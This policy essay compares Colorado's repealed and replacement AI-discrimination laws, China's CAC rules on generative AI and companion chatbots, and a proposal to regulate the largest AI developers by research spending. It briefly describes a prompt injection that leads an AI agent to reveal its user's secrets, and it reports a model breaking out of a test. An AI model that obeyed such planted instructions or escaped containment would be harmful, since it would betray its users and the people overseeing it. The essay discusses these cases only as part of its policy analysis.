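SB 24-205 would have applied to anyone in Colorado who used AI to help choose employees, tenants or borrowers. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a Texas bill, HB 1709, to show how far such a law can extend. They argue that a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment under the bill, even if it owned no AI. This is because the platform uses algorithms to choose who sees the advertisement, which affects who hears about the job.

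Texas's HB 1709 never became law, and the American law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) now lists Texas among the states whose AI laws generally cover narrower categories of use.

Under SB 24-205, the number of assessments would have grown with the number of users. Suppose one company sells scoring software to 1,000 employers with more than 50 staff each. A rule on the seller requires one company to test the product. SB 24-205 would also have required the employers to write a total of 1,000 assessments of it a year. The law would have reduced this work by making sellers supply much of the information, letting one assessment cover several comparable systems, and accepting similar assessments written for other laws.

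Some of that repetition would have been useful, because the same software can have different effects at different employers. In an invented example, older applicants score somewhat lower on average. One employer interviews everyone who scores above 40, as 90% of younger applicants and 79% of older ones do. Another needs few staff and sets its minimum at 80, which 20% of younger applicants and 9% of older ones reach. Older applicants have nearly nine-tenths of the younger ones' chance of an interview at the first employer, but less than half at the second. The seller cannot assess this effect alone because it does not choose the cut-off.

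Legislators can also limit the burden by narrowing which decisions trigger the law. SB 26-189 excludes advertising from consequential decisions, which removes the Texas problem but also means the law doesn't cover a job advertisement that an algorithm shows mainly to people under 40.

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027 but have different limits. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover only businesses that meet a revenue or data-use threshold, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue, and only when software substantially replaces human judgment. An employer in California is outside the rules if its recruiter properly considers the software's score and can override it, while in Colorado the same employer is covered if the score affects the result.

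### What consumer groups say was lost

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, objected to the repeal. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) says the state lost the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, which it calls "important safety and testing requirements". EPIC also complains that SB 26-189 exempts many of the industries most likely to use such systems, and that people whose rights a company violates cannot sue under it.

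The second complaint also applies to SB 24-205, which gave individuals no right to sue. That law had exemptions for insurers, banks and some health-care recommendations, but the health-care exemption in SB 26-189 is much broader. Most of the new law doesn't apply to hospitals and health insurers covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA, except when they make employment decisions. They still have to tell patients in general terms that they use advanced technologies, and give more information when software helps decide who gets financial assistance.

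EPIC's point about testing is the stronger one, because the duties that legislators removed would have protected people who never complained. The right to an explanation or a correction helps only people who suspect a mistake and have time to pursue it.

### What ended the first law

When Polis signed SB 24-205, he wrote a letter urging legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes his objection to a "complex compliance regime". Polis then formed a working group to propose changes.

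Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, which Polis had called partly for this purpose, they moved the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to Werner (2024), *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*. This first amendment came about fifteen months after the law was adopted and delayed it by five months.

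Federal pressure grew as the new date approached, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On 9 April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued Colorado, claiming that the law violated the First Amendment. In its complaint, xAI (2026) described the law as an attempt to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) reports that the company also made arguments about interstate commerce, due process and equal protection.

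The US Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) reports. One of its officials accused Colorado of promoting "a radical, far left worldview", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The department's lawyers could point to an awkward exemption in SB 24-205, whose definition of algorithmic discrimination left out systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

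The order of events suggests that the lawsuit did not produce the replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Polis had published draft language in March, before xAI sued. That draft made developers liable for discrimination when deployers used their products as designed, a rule that remains in SB 26-189. According to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), legislators introduced the new bill on 1 May and Polis signed it thirteen days later. Robert Rodriguez, the senator who had sponsored the first law, also sponsored the second, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) describes broad support from both parties.

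The expected cost and complexity of compliance seem to have been the main reason for the repeal. Polis raised that objection in 2024, before any lawsuit or federal order, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports "extensive pushback by industry". The effect of lobbying by itself is harder to judge because the governor already agreed with the lobbyists. He supported a Republican proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to EPIC, while his own attorney general opposed it. The December order came before the March draft, so federal pressure may have influenced the text. That pressure and the June deadline also made another postponement less attractive.

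Because the law never took effect, nobody could measure its actual cost. Legislators acted on a forecast of that cost, which businesses had an interest in exaggerating.

Technical change explains almost none of the repeal. Between the two signings, developers released the first reasoning models and agents began to complete paid freelance work, but the first law's definition fits an agent that ranks job applicants as well as it fits a simple scoring program. Slow lawmaking did not cause the repeal either. The legislature passed the law in only 28 days, and the governor already wanted it repaired when he signed it, which better supports Dickinson and Frazier's warning against haste. The repeal does not support their claim that statutes are hard to undo, because it came before businesses had settled around the law.

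### The rules and the lawsuit

SB 26-189 requires Attorney General Phil Weiser to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027, the same day the duties begin. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, Weiser's office collected informal comments until 13 July, filed a draft on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. The draft also covers a separate new law on chatbots. A revised version followed on 6 October.

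Business groups want more time to comply. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks that the rules apply no earlier than twelve months after final publication. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw replies that such a promise is not binding. Crenshaw also complains that the office has not estimated the rules' cost to businesses. At the hearing, banks and technology companies raised possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

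The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the same draft a positive step but said deployers could use some of its provisions to evade their responsibilities. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams made the same criticism when she testified at the hearing.

The lawsuit has continued despite the law's repeal. On 27 April, at the joint request of xAI and Weiser, a federal court barred Weiser from starting any enforcement or investigation until 14 days after it rules on xAI's coming request for an injunction. The order also applies to any replacement that legislators passed in the same session, including SB 26-189. Under the order, Weiser cannot later punish violations committed during the pause.

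After the replacement passed, xAI had until 11 June to file a new request. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the case was still pending and enforcement still suspended. EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot. Sequeira (2026) found in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal of July 2026 still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after its repeal.

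On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date. If the court's order remains in force on that date, companies will have duties that Weiser cannot yet enforce. His department will also have few staff for enforcement, as legislators gave it $46,190 for the new law in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

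## China's rules for AI services offered to the public

China has no general AI statute. Instead, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), writes rules for one kind of AI service at a time, usually with several ministries. Each of the four sets of rules below took effect less than a year after its draft was published, while the EU's first AI bans took 45 months.

| Rules | Draft | Adopted | Applied from | Draft to adoption | Adoption to application |
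|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 301 days | 46 days |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 90 days | 36 days |
| Labelling | 14 September 2024 | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 174 days | 178 days |
| Human-like companions | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 104 days | 96 days |

"Deep synthesis" means using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. According to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), the technology company Tencent popularised the term as a milder name for deepfakes. The labelling rules require both visible and hidden marks on AI-generated content.

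These figures somewhat understate how long China takes to make rules, because much of the bargaining takes place before the CAC publishes a draft. Between 2017 and 2019, the Communist Party identified deepfakes as a threat, and in December 2020 its Central Committee called for measures against them. The deep synthesis rules took effect 25 months after that call.

The CAC adopted its deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. As Sheehan points out, they already covered most generative AI on paper, since they mentioned synthetic text. The CAC still published a new draft 137 days after adopting them, with almost the same scope but more detail on text and training data. The older rules remain in use. Developers still register chatbots under them, and the 2023 measures refer to them for labelling. Because the CAC tends to add a rule where others would amend one, the closest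 equivalent to a revision time is the 227 days between the adoption of the two sets.

### A line between development and deployment

Under Article 2, China's 2023 measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide content to the public in mainland China, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The measures apply regardless of training compute, company size or the purpose of the service.

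The final text resolved an ambiguity in the April draft about which research and development the rules covered. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translate the draft as covering research and development as well as public services. The Chinese sentence can also mean only research and development that leads to a public service.

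Suppose the supermarket chain were in Shanghai and ranked job applicants with its own generative model. This would probably count as internal use because the applicants never use the model, so the measures' requirement that providers prevent discrimination, including by age, would not apply to the chain. If it switched to an agent that interviews applicants by telephone, the measures would probably apply because the model would be producing speech for members of the public, although the danger to a 58-year-old applicant would be much the same.

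Once a service is public, the rules also cover how it was developed. The provider must have used lawfully obtained training data, respected intellectual property and given clear instructions to the people who labelled the data. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors. The exemption therefore postpones the supervision of training until launch. The rules are less clear about a developer that only publishes a model's weights, since they mention services and programming interfaces but not downloads.

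### What changed between draft and final text

The public could comment on the draft until 10 May 2023, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. The CAC and six other bodies adopted a much looser text two months later.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
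| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment and filing | Required before any public service | Required for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
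| Users | Must give their real identity | Must sign a service agreement if they register |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No fines of its own, but regulators can suspend the service |

The change to the rule on output mattered most. A language model predicts likely text and cannot guarantee that it is true, so Sheehan called the draft's demand for accuracy "a potentially insurmountable hurdle". Adopting the draft unchanged would have been the mistake that Dickinson and Frazier expect of hasty lawmakers, but a month of comments was enough to prevent it. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, found the final measures more tolerant of immature services and more concerned with encouraging innovation than the draft. The change to the rule on users' identity made less difference than it seems to, because the deep synthesis rules require identity checks anyway.

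### Security assessment and filing

The measures say little about how a company gets a chatbot approved. The fullest account comes from Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article for the newsletter ChinaTalk that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. At that time the process ran roughly as follows:

1. The company enters its algorithm in an online registry that the CAC had set up for recommendation algorithms in 2022. It describes the service and the type of algorithm and attaches a report assessing its own security. This step is largely a formality.
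2. If the product generates content for the public, a second and much harder filing follows. The lawyers disagreed about whether the company starts it or waits for the CAC to ask.
3. The company submits a longer security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
4. It opens test accounts for the provincial branch of the CAC, and officials or outside contractors try the model before launch.
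5. If the answers don't satisfy them, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. This can take several rounds.
6. The authorities add the model to a public list of successful filings, and they stay in contact with the company after launch.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, reports that lawyers say many firms now only have to register their assessments. Sheehan replies that officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. For public chatbots the evidence favours Sheehan, because officials test the products and send some back, which a registry does not normally do.

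By August 2024 the CAC had accepted 190 models. In May, the Chinese news outlet 36kr had counted 305 Chinese models, about 45% of which had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, because 60 of the 305 came from research institutions that may never have wanted to launch them.

### The rules on companions

The newest rules cover chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* explains that the 2023 measures focused on content, algorithms and data and gave little guidance on these chatbots or on autonomous agents.

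As with the 2023 measures, the final rules have a narrower scope than the draft. The draft, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with people. The final text covers only those whose emotional interaction is ongoing. It also excludes customer service, work assistants, education and research, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

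Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must assess the service's safety before launch, after a significant technical change, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. App stores must check that the provider has done this assessment before listing the app. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* confirms that the rules have applied since 15 July 2026.

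The rules adapt to new models without an amendment because a significant change in technology triggers a new assessment. The user thresholds are based on the number of users, so better training methods do not make them outdated.

### Why the rules come quickly, and the price

China can issue these rules quickly mainly because the CAC and the ministries adopt them under existing statutes, so no legislature has to vote. They also keep each rule narrow and reuse the same tools, above all the algorithm registry. The 2023 and 2026 measures are called "interim", which makes it easier to adopt an imperfect text. Phrases such as "capacity for social mobilization" let officials decide later whom a rule covers. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

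Higher-ranking rules move much more slowly in China too. The regulation on internet services issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, dates from 2000. The CAC opened a consultation on a thorough revision of it in January 2021 and a second one on 3 July 2026. The new draft has a section on AI-based services, according to Xinhua's *事关互联网信息服务 国家网信办再次公开征求意见* (2026). The two consultations were five and a half years apart, which is already longer than the EU took to enact its AI Act.

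The rules' low rank also means weak penalties, because Chinese law limits the fines that ministries can create by themselves. The maximum fine under the companion rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only if a violation has endangered life or health and caused harm. A large company would fear an order to close the service far more than a fine of that size.

The most serious drawback of these rules is political censorship. The 2023 measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. Sheehan describes information control as a central goal of the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content is the top priority in the official tests. The state can examine a chatbot before its release, a step no American regulator could require under SB 1047, but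 it uses this power mainly to control what the chatbot writes.

Companies can do little about a rule they consider unlawful. Chinese courts review particular decisions by officials, but the Administrative Litigation Law does not let anyone sue over a ministry's rule itself. Officials may never make a decision on a filing that a company could challenge, because they keep asking for changes instead of refusing it. In Colorado, by contrast, xAI could sue over the state's law before it took effect.

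The same discretion makes the process hard to predict. The lawyers reported that requirements differed between companies and changed within months, and that some products meant only for businesses may also need the second filing. The CAC struggled with the number of applications and considered reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may sell to businesses instead of the public, or launch abroad while they wait.

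### The debate over a comprehensive AI law

After the CAC issued the 2023 measures, the law firm CMS wrote that a draft AI law was awaiting deliberation by the Standing Committee of China's legislature. More than three years later, China still has no such law. In May 2026 the State Council planned to speed up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI, but the legislature planned only research and drafting, with deliberation if circumstances allowed. On 3 November an official of the state planning commission again promised to accelerate the work, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

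Some Chinese scholars defend waiting to pass a single AI law. In an interview in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (李, 2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues for "small, fast and flexible" rules first and a single law once conditions are ripe. Zhi thinks industries use AI so differently that a law for all of them could end up as empty principles. Zhi would still give algorithm filing and security assessment a higher legal rank, so that they have more authority and are easier to enforce. Dai Xin of Peking University wants the law to set out which values matter and who decides what, while leaving room for experiments.

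Their proposals would keep the fast rules and put a slower law above them, which could reduce uncertainty about who may demand what from a company. The process would become more independent of the government only if the law also let companies contest the rules, which neither scholar proposes in the interview.

### Dangers before release

The 2023 measures would not apply to a Chinese developer that tested a dangerous model for months without offering it to the public. If the model broke out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, hacking laws would apply, but the measures would not have required the developer to take precautions beforehand. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have a similar gap.

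Ethics review is the closest China has come to filling this gap. Ten government departments published trial measures on 2 April 2026, effective the same day (Han Kun, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work, and some high-risk activities also need a review by outside experts. The high-risk examples in the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* are systems that can sway public opinion, affect people's emotions or make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake. The last of these could include an agent under test, but the list's drafters seem to have had products in mind, and the list doesn't mention hacking or biological weapons.

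China's security minister, Chen Yixin, wants the law to go further. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises an article in which he called for specific laws on AI research and development as well as on applications. He warned that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and write malicious software, and complained that it is outpacing existing laws. Yet the Chinese government can adopt a rule within three months of publishing a draft. The 2023 measures don't cover research because the CAC and the ministries chose to exempt it.

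## The proposal to regulate the few largest developers

The Chinese and European rules both leave out much of what a developer does before releasing a model. In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed covering this work by regulating the company instead of its models or their uses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must aim at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people, or better, so a bank that spends $2 billion on software to detect fraud would be outside the law. Because planned spending counts, a rich new laboratory would be covered during its first year. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another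 amount or count only spending on computing. They also leave narrow systems, such as the supermarket's ranking software, to other laws.

### Why companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect an entity-based trigger to need fewer revisions than a model-based one, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. They write that most supporters of SB 1047 in 2024 wanted it to cover the successors of GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of a broad index of AI abilities in October 2026, with Google close behind. That three of the four companies were still in front after several generations of models supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasoning.

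The amounts developers spend are much less stable. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, much like the size of the largest training runs. A fixed dollar threshold could therefore go out of date about as quickly as a fixed compute threshold. If spending rose fourfold a year across the industry, a company that spends $60 million today would be spending nearly $1 billion two years from now.

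A spending trigger still holds up better than a compute threshold when a developer finds a cheaper way to train. The developer's next model may fall below the compute threshold, but a company in a race will probably spend the savings on more research and stay above $1 billion. Legislators can also follow company spending more easily than they can follow training methods.

The stronger argument is that some dangers aren't properties of a model at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan give several examples:

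- A developer guards a powerful training method badly, and a foreign government steals it and builds its own models.
- A developer fails to vet new employees, and one of them sabotages its safety systems.
- A developer quietly abolishes the internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures.
- A developer never sells its best model but uses it to trade on financial markets.
- A developer has one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker model that does. Together they are a greater risk than either alone.

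None of these depends on the training compute of a particular model. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also fits the argument, because duties on OpenAI as a company could have covered how it ran and monitored the test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against applying the law to any model that turns out to be dangerous, because developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, and the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these abilities. A trigger based on the company's spending applies whatever the tests find.

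Entity-based regulation also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. A law that requires a safety report for each new model has to specify how large a change makes a model new. An entity-based law could instead require the company to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found, and to file another report when it makes a major decision that could cause severe harm, whether it calls that decision a release, an update or an experiment.

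### Banks and drugs

American law regulates medicines mainly product by product. A company spends years developing and testing a drug, then asks for approval. Once a pill has left the factory, almost nothing the company does can make that pill more dangerous. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe account risky overnight, so American regulators supervise the bank itself, often with requirements that depend on its size.

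Ball and Ramakrishnan think a large AI developer resembles a bank. Hundreds of millions of people may rely on its systems while attackers keep looking for new ways to misuse them. For instance, an attacker can hide instructions on a web page to trick an AI agent that reads it into revealing its user's secrets. A model that passed every test before release can become unsafe when someone discovers such a trick, and only continuous monitoring will reveal the problem.

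The comparison works best for models the developer runs on its own servers. A company that has published a model's weights cannot monitor or repair the copies, so it is more like the drug maker, except that other people can modify its product. Bank supervisors also have established measures to check, such as how much capital a bank holds against losses. AI has no equally accepted measure of safety, so an AI supervisor would have to rely more on judgment.

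### From disclosure to licensing

The proposal settles who has duties but not what the duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that they may disagree with each other about that, and they describe a range of possibilities:

| Level of regulation | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell the government or the public how it trains and tests models, how it uses them internally, and when dangerous abilities appear |
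| Risk management | Write and follow procedures for the new kinds of risk that its work creates |
| Internal governance | Appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors for its riskiest decisions |
| Licensing, as for nuclear power stations | Get an operating licence for each site, accept continuous inspection, and give staff security clearances and formal training |

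They endorse only some form of meaningful disclosure. Disclosure would do the least harm if the threshold covered the wrong companies, and it would help legislators decide whether they needed anything stricter. Errors in the threshold would be far more serious under a licensing law, because a company covered by mistake might have to stop work.

### How few companies there are

Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies building frontier systems at five to ten. The proposal depends on this number staying small, since a regulator can get to know ten companies well but not a thousand.

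Capital spending looks like strong evidence of concentration. In October 2026, Fortune put that year's plans at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent company), about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. That adds up to as much as $740 billion. Parekh (2026) notes in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* that Amazon left its plan unchanged at the end of the month, although it had just reported negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion.

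Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, estimates that these four companies and Oracle also owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, largely because it designs its own chips.

But these figures cover the owners of data centres, who only partly overlap with the companies that train frontier models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent much of their capacity to others, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers had for research and serving customers combined, measured as the equivalent number of NVIDIA H100 chips.

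| Developer | Estimated capacity, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main source of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100s | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
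| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The five together had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. The world had around 20 million in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The two figures are from different dates, but frontier laboratories evidently had less than half of the world's AI computing power.

If legislators measured spending on AI hardware, they would cover Oracle, which rents out chips, but might miss Anthropic, which rents them. A trigger based on research spending would cover developers that rent. At the price of $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim and Koessler assumed, $1 billion rents about 63,000 H100s for a year. SpaceXAI, the smallest developer in the table, had almost ten times as many. Even if it used only a tenth of them for research, it would be close to the threshold before counting staff pay.

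The number of companies training models near the frontier depends on how far behind the leader one looks. There are six American companies, counting Amazon, which has a large model called Ergo. At least four Chinese companies also make powerful models: Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Ten companies are few enough to supervise closely, but no single government has authority over all of them.

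### What cloud providers could report

OpenAI and Anthropic rent their hardware from cloud providers, which keep records of how much they use. A provider knows who its customer is, which chips the customer rented and for how long, how the chips were connected, and what the customer paid. A government could require providers to report customers above a certain size.

Such reports could check both spending and compute triggers. Invoices show whether a developer's reported spending is plausible. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says that OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion in costs for 2025, so Microsoft's records alone would have shown payments far above $1 billion. Rental records show the most training compute a customer could have got from the rented chips. For example, a customer that rented 100,000 connected H100s for a month could have reached 10^26 operations.

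The provider cannot tell from an invoice what a model can do or whether the developer guards it properly. It also may not know how much of the rented capacity goes to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, so a bill of $1.5 billion might include only $750 million of research. For a developer near the threshold, the regulator would still need the developer's own accounts.

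Reports from cloud providers would also leave gaps. Google and Meta train models on their own machines, so no outside supplier could confirm their figures. OpenAI uses several clouds, so a regulator would have to add up their reports. Some suppliers also compete with their customers, as Google does with Anthropic, which is a reason to send reports to the government in confidence. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic is moving part of its work to dedicated infrastructure called Anthropic Direct. Depending on who owns and operates that infrastructure, cloud companies may see less of Anthropic's computing.

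The United States is well placed to collect these reports. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 had gone there, compared with about 10% to China.

### Four triggers compared

The table compares the $1 billion research threshold with three alternatives: $500 million in yearly revenue, $100 million spent on training one model, and 10^26 FLOP of training compute. It applies all four to Google, Anthropic, Moonshot and an invented laboratory. The laboratory spends $1.5 billion a year on research with investors' money and has $20 million in yearly revenue. Most of its budget goes to experiments and salaries. Its largest training run cost $60 million, which buys about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP at $1.80 per chip-hour.

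| Trigger | Google | Anthropic | Invented laboratory | Moonshot AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion a year on frontier research | Yes (estimate) | Yes (estimate) | Yes | Unknown |
| $500 million a year in revenue | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| $100 million to train one model | Yes (estimate) | Yes (estimate) | No | Probably not (rough estimate) |
| 10^26 FLOP to train one model | Yes (estimate) | Yes (estimate) | No | Probably not (rough estimate) |

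Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its research spending is almost as clear, because if only a tenth of its current computing bill went to research, that would be about $4 billion a year. Google DeepMind had more computing capacity than Anthropic at the end of 2025, so the same reasoning applies to it.

The answers about individual training runs are less certain. The highest figure in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the top seven models all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, according to Our World in Data. No Anthropic model is among the seven, but about half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Anthropic certainly had enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations, which would have taken about 24 days on a tenth of those it was using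 at the end of 2025.

The estimate for Moonshot depends on assumptions. Its model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology. If the model uses about 3% of them for each token, as Trinity Large does, and Moonshot trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.1 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of roughly $14 million. Kimi K3 would have to use about 30% of its parameters for each token to reach 10^26 operations. The calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which could add substantially to the total, and Moonshot may have used more computation to train the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

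All four triggers cover the companies everyone already has in mind, so the choice matters mainly for less obvious cases. A revenue threshold is the easiest to check because companies already keep audited accounts of their sales, and American states have since enacted such thresholds. But it could exempt the invented laboratory for years while the laboratory worked on something dangerous. Only the research threshold covers that laboratory. If the laboratory spent $200 million on a single training run, the training thresholds would cover it too, but the revenue threshold still would not.

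Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid as a step towards their proposal. A company that had trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations, or for more than $100 million, would have duties covering all its risky work, including its security and its smaller models. Measuring training compute would still be a problem, but a smaller one, because a developer with one model clearly above the threshold would gain nothing by keeping the next one just below it.

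### Splitting the company

A developer could try to evade a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has long dealt with this tactic. Courts can hold owners responsible for a company that exists only to shield them. Labour law can treat closely connected companies as one employer, and banking law looks at who controls a group of companies. With so few possible developers, regulators would recognize a sudden split into five small laboratories in the same building as evasion.

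These tests work less well on companies that are independent. Suppose three developers with no common owner each spend $600 million on a shared model, for a total of $1.8 billion. A statute could count the whole cost of a joint project against every participant. It would also need a rule for research that one company pays another to do.

Accounting could cause more trouble than corporate structure. A company with $1.1 billion of research spending could get under the threshold by describing $200 million of it as product development. Anthropic and Google spend too much for this to help them, so disputes would concern the smallest companies the law was meant to cover.

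### Helping the largest companies

A law written for a few large developers could also protect them from competition. These companies would deal with the regulator constantly, know its staff and help shape its idea of good practice. A newcomer that reached the threshold would then have to meet standards designed around its rivals.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high threshold has the opposite effect, because it spares start-ups the cost of complying. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 1% of a $1 billion research budget but half of a $20 million one. This argument is convincing for disclosure duties but weaker for licensing, since a challenger would need official permission just as it became large enough to compete, and the established companies would have a strong incentive to call for caution.

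Concentration is rising even without such a law. The five largest owners increased their share of AI computing power by eight percentage points in under two years. The price of chips and data centres already keeps most companies out of frontier training, and a disclosure duty would add little to that barrier.

### Foreign developers

The United States could apply a spending threshold to a foreign company that sells AI services to Americans, and block its sales if the company refused to comply. The United States has much less power over a company such as Moonshot that publishes model weights abroad.

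Moonshot's results are evidence that American law would miss at least one developer that matters, even though Chinese companies own little of the world's AI computing power. At the end of 2025 they owned just over 5% of it, according to Epoch AI, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

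Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that strict limits on who may have powerful models could work without close cooperation between governments. A national law on the largest developers can still reduce the risk of theft or accidents at those developers, but it cannot set the safety standard for every model the country's citizens use.

### How long the largest developers stay ahead

The most serious objection is that dangerous abilities spread to companies below any sensible spending threshold. How much this weakens the proposal depends on how quickly the abilities spread.

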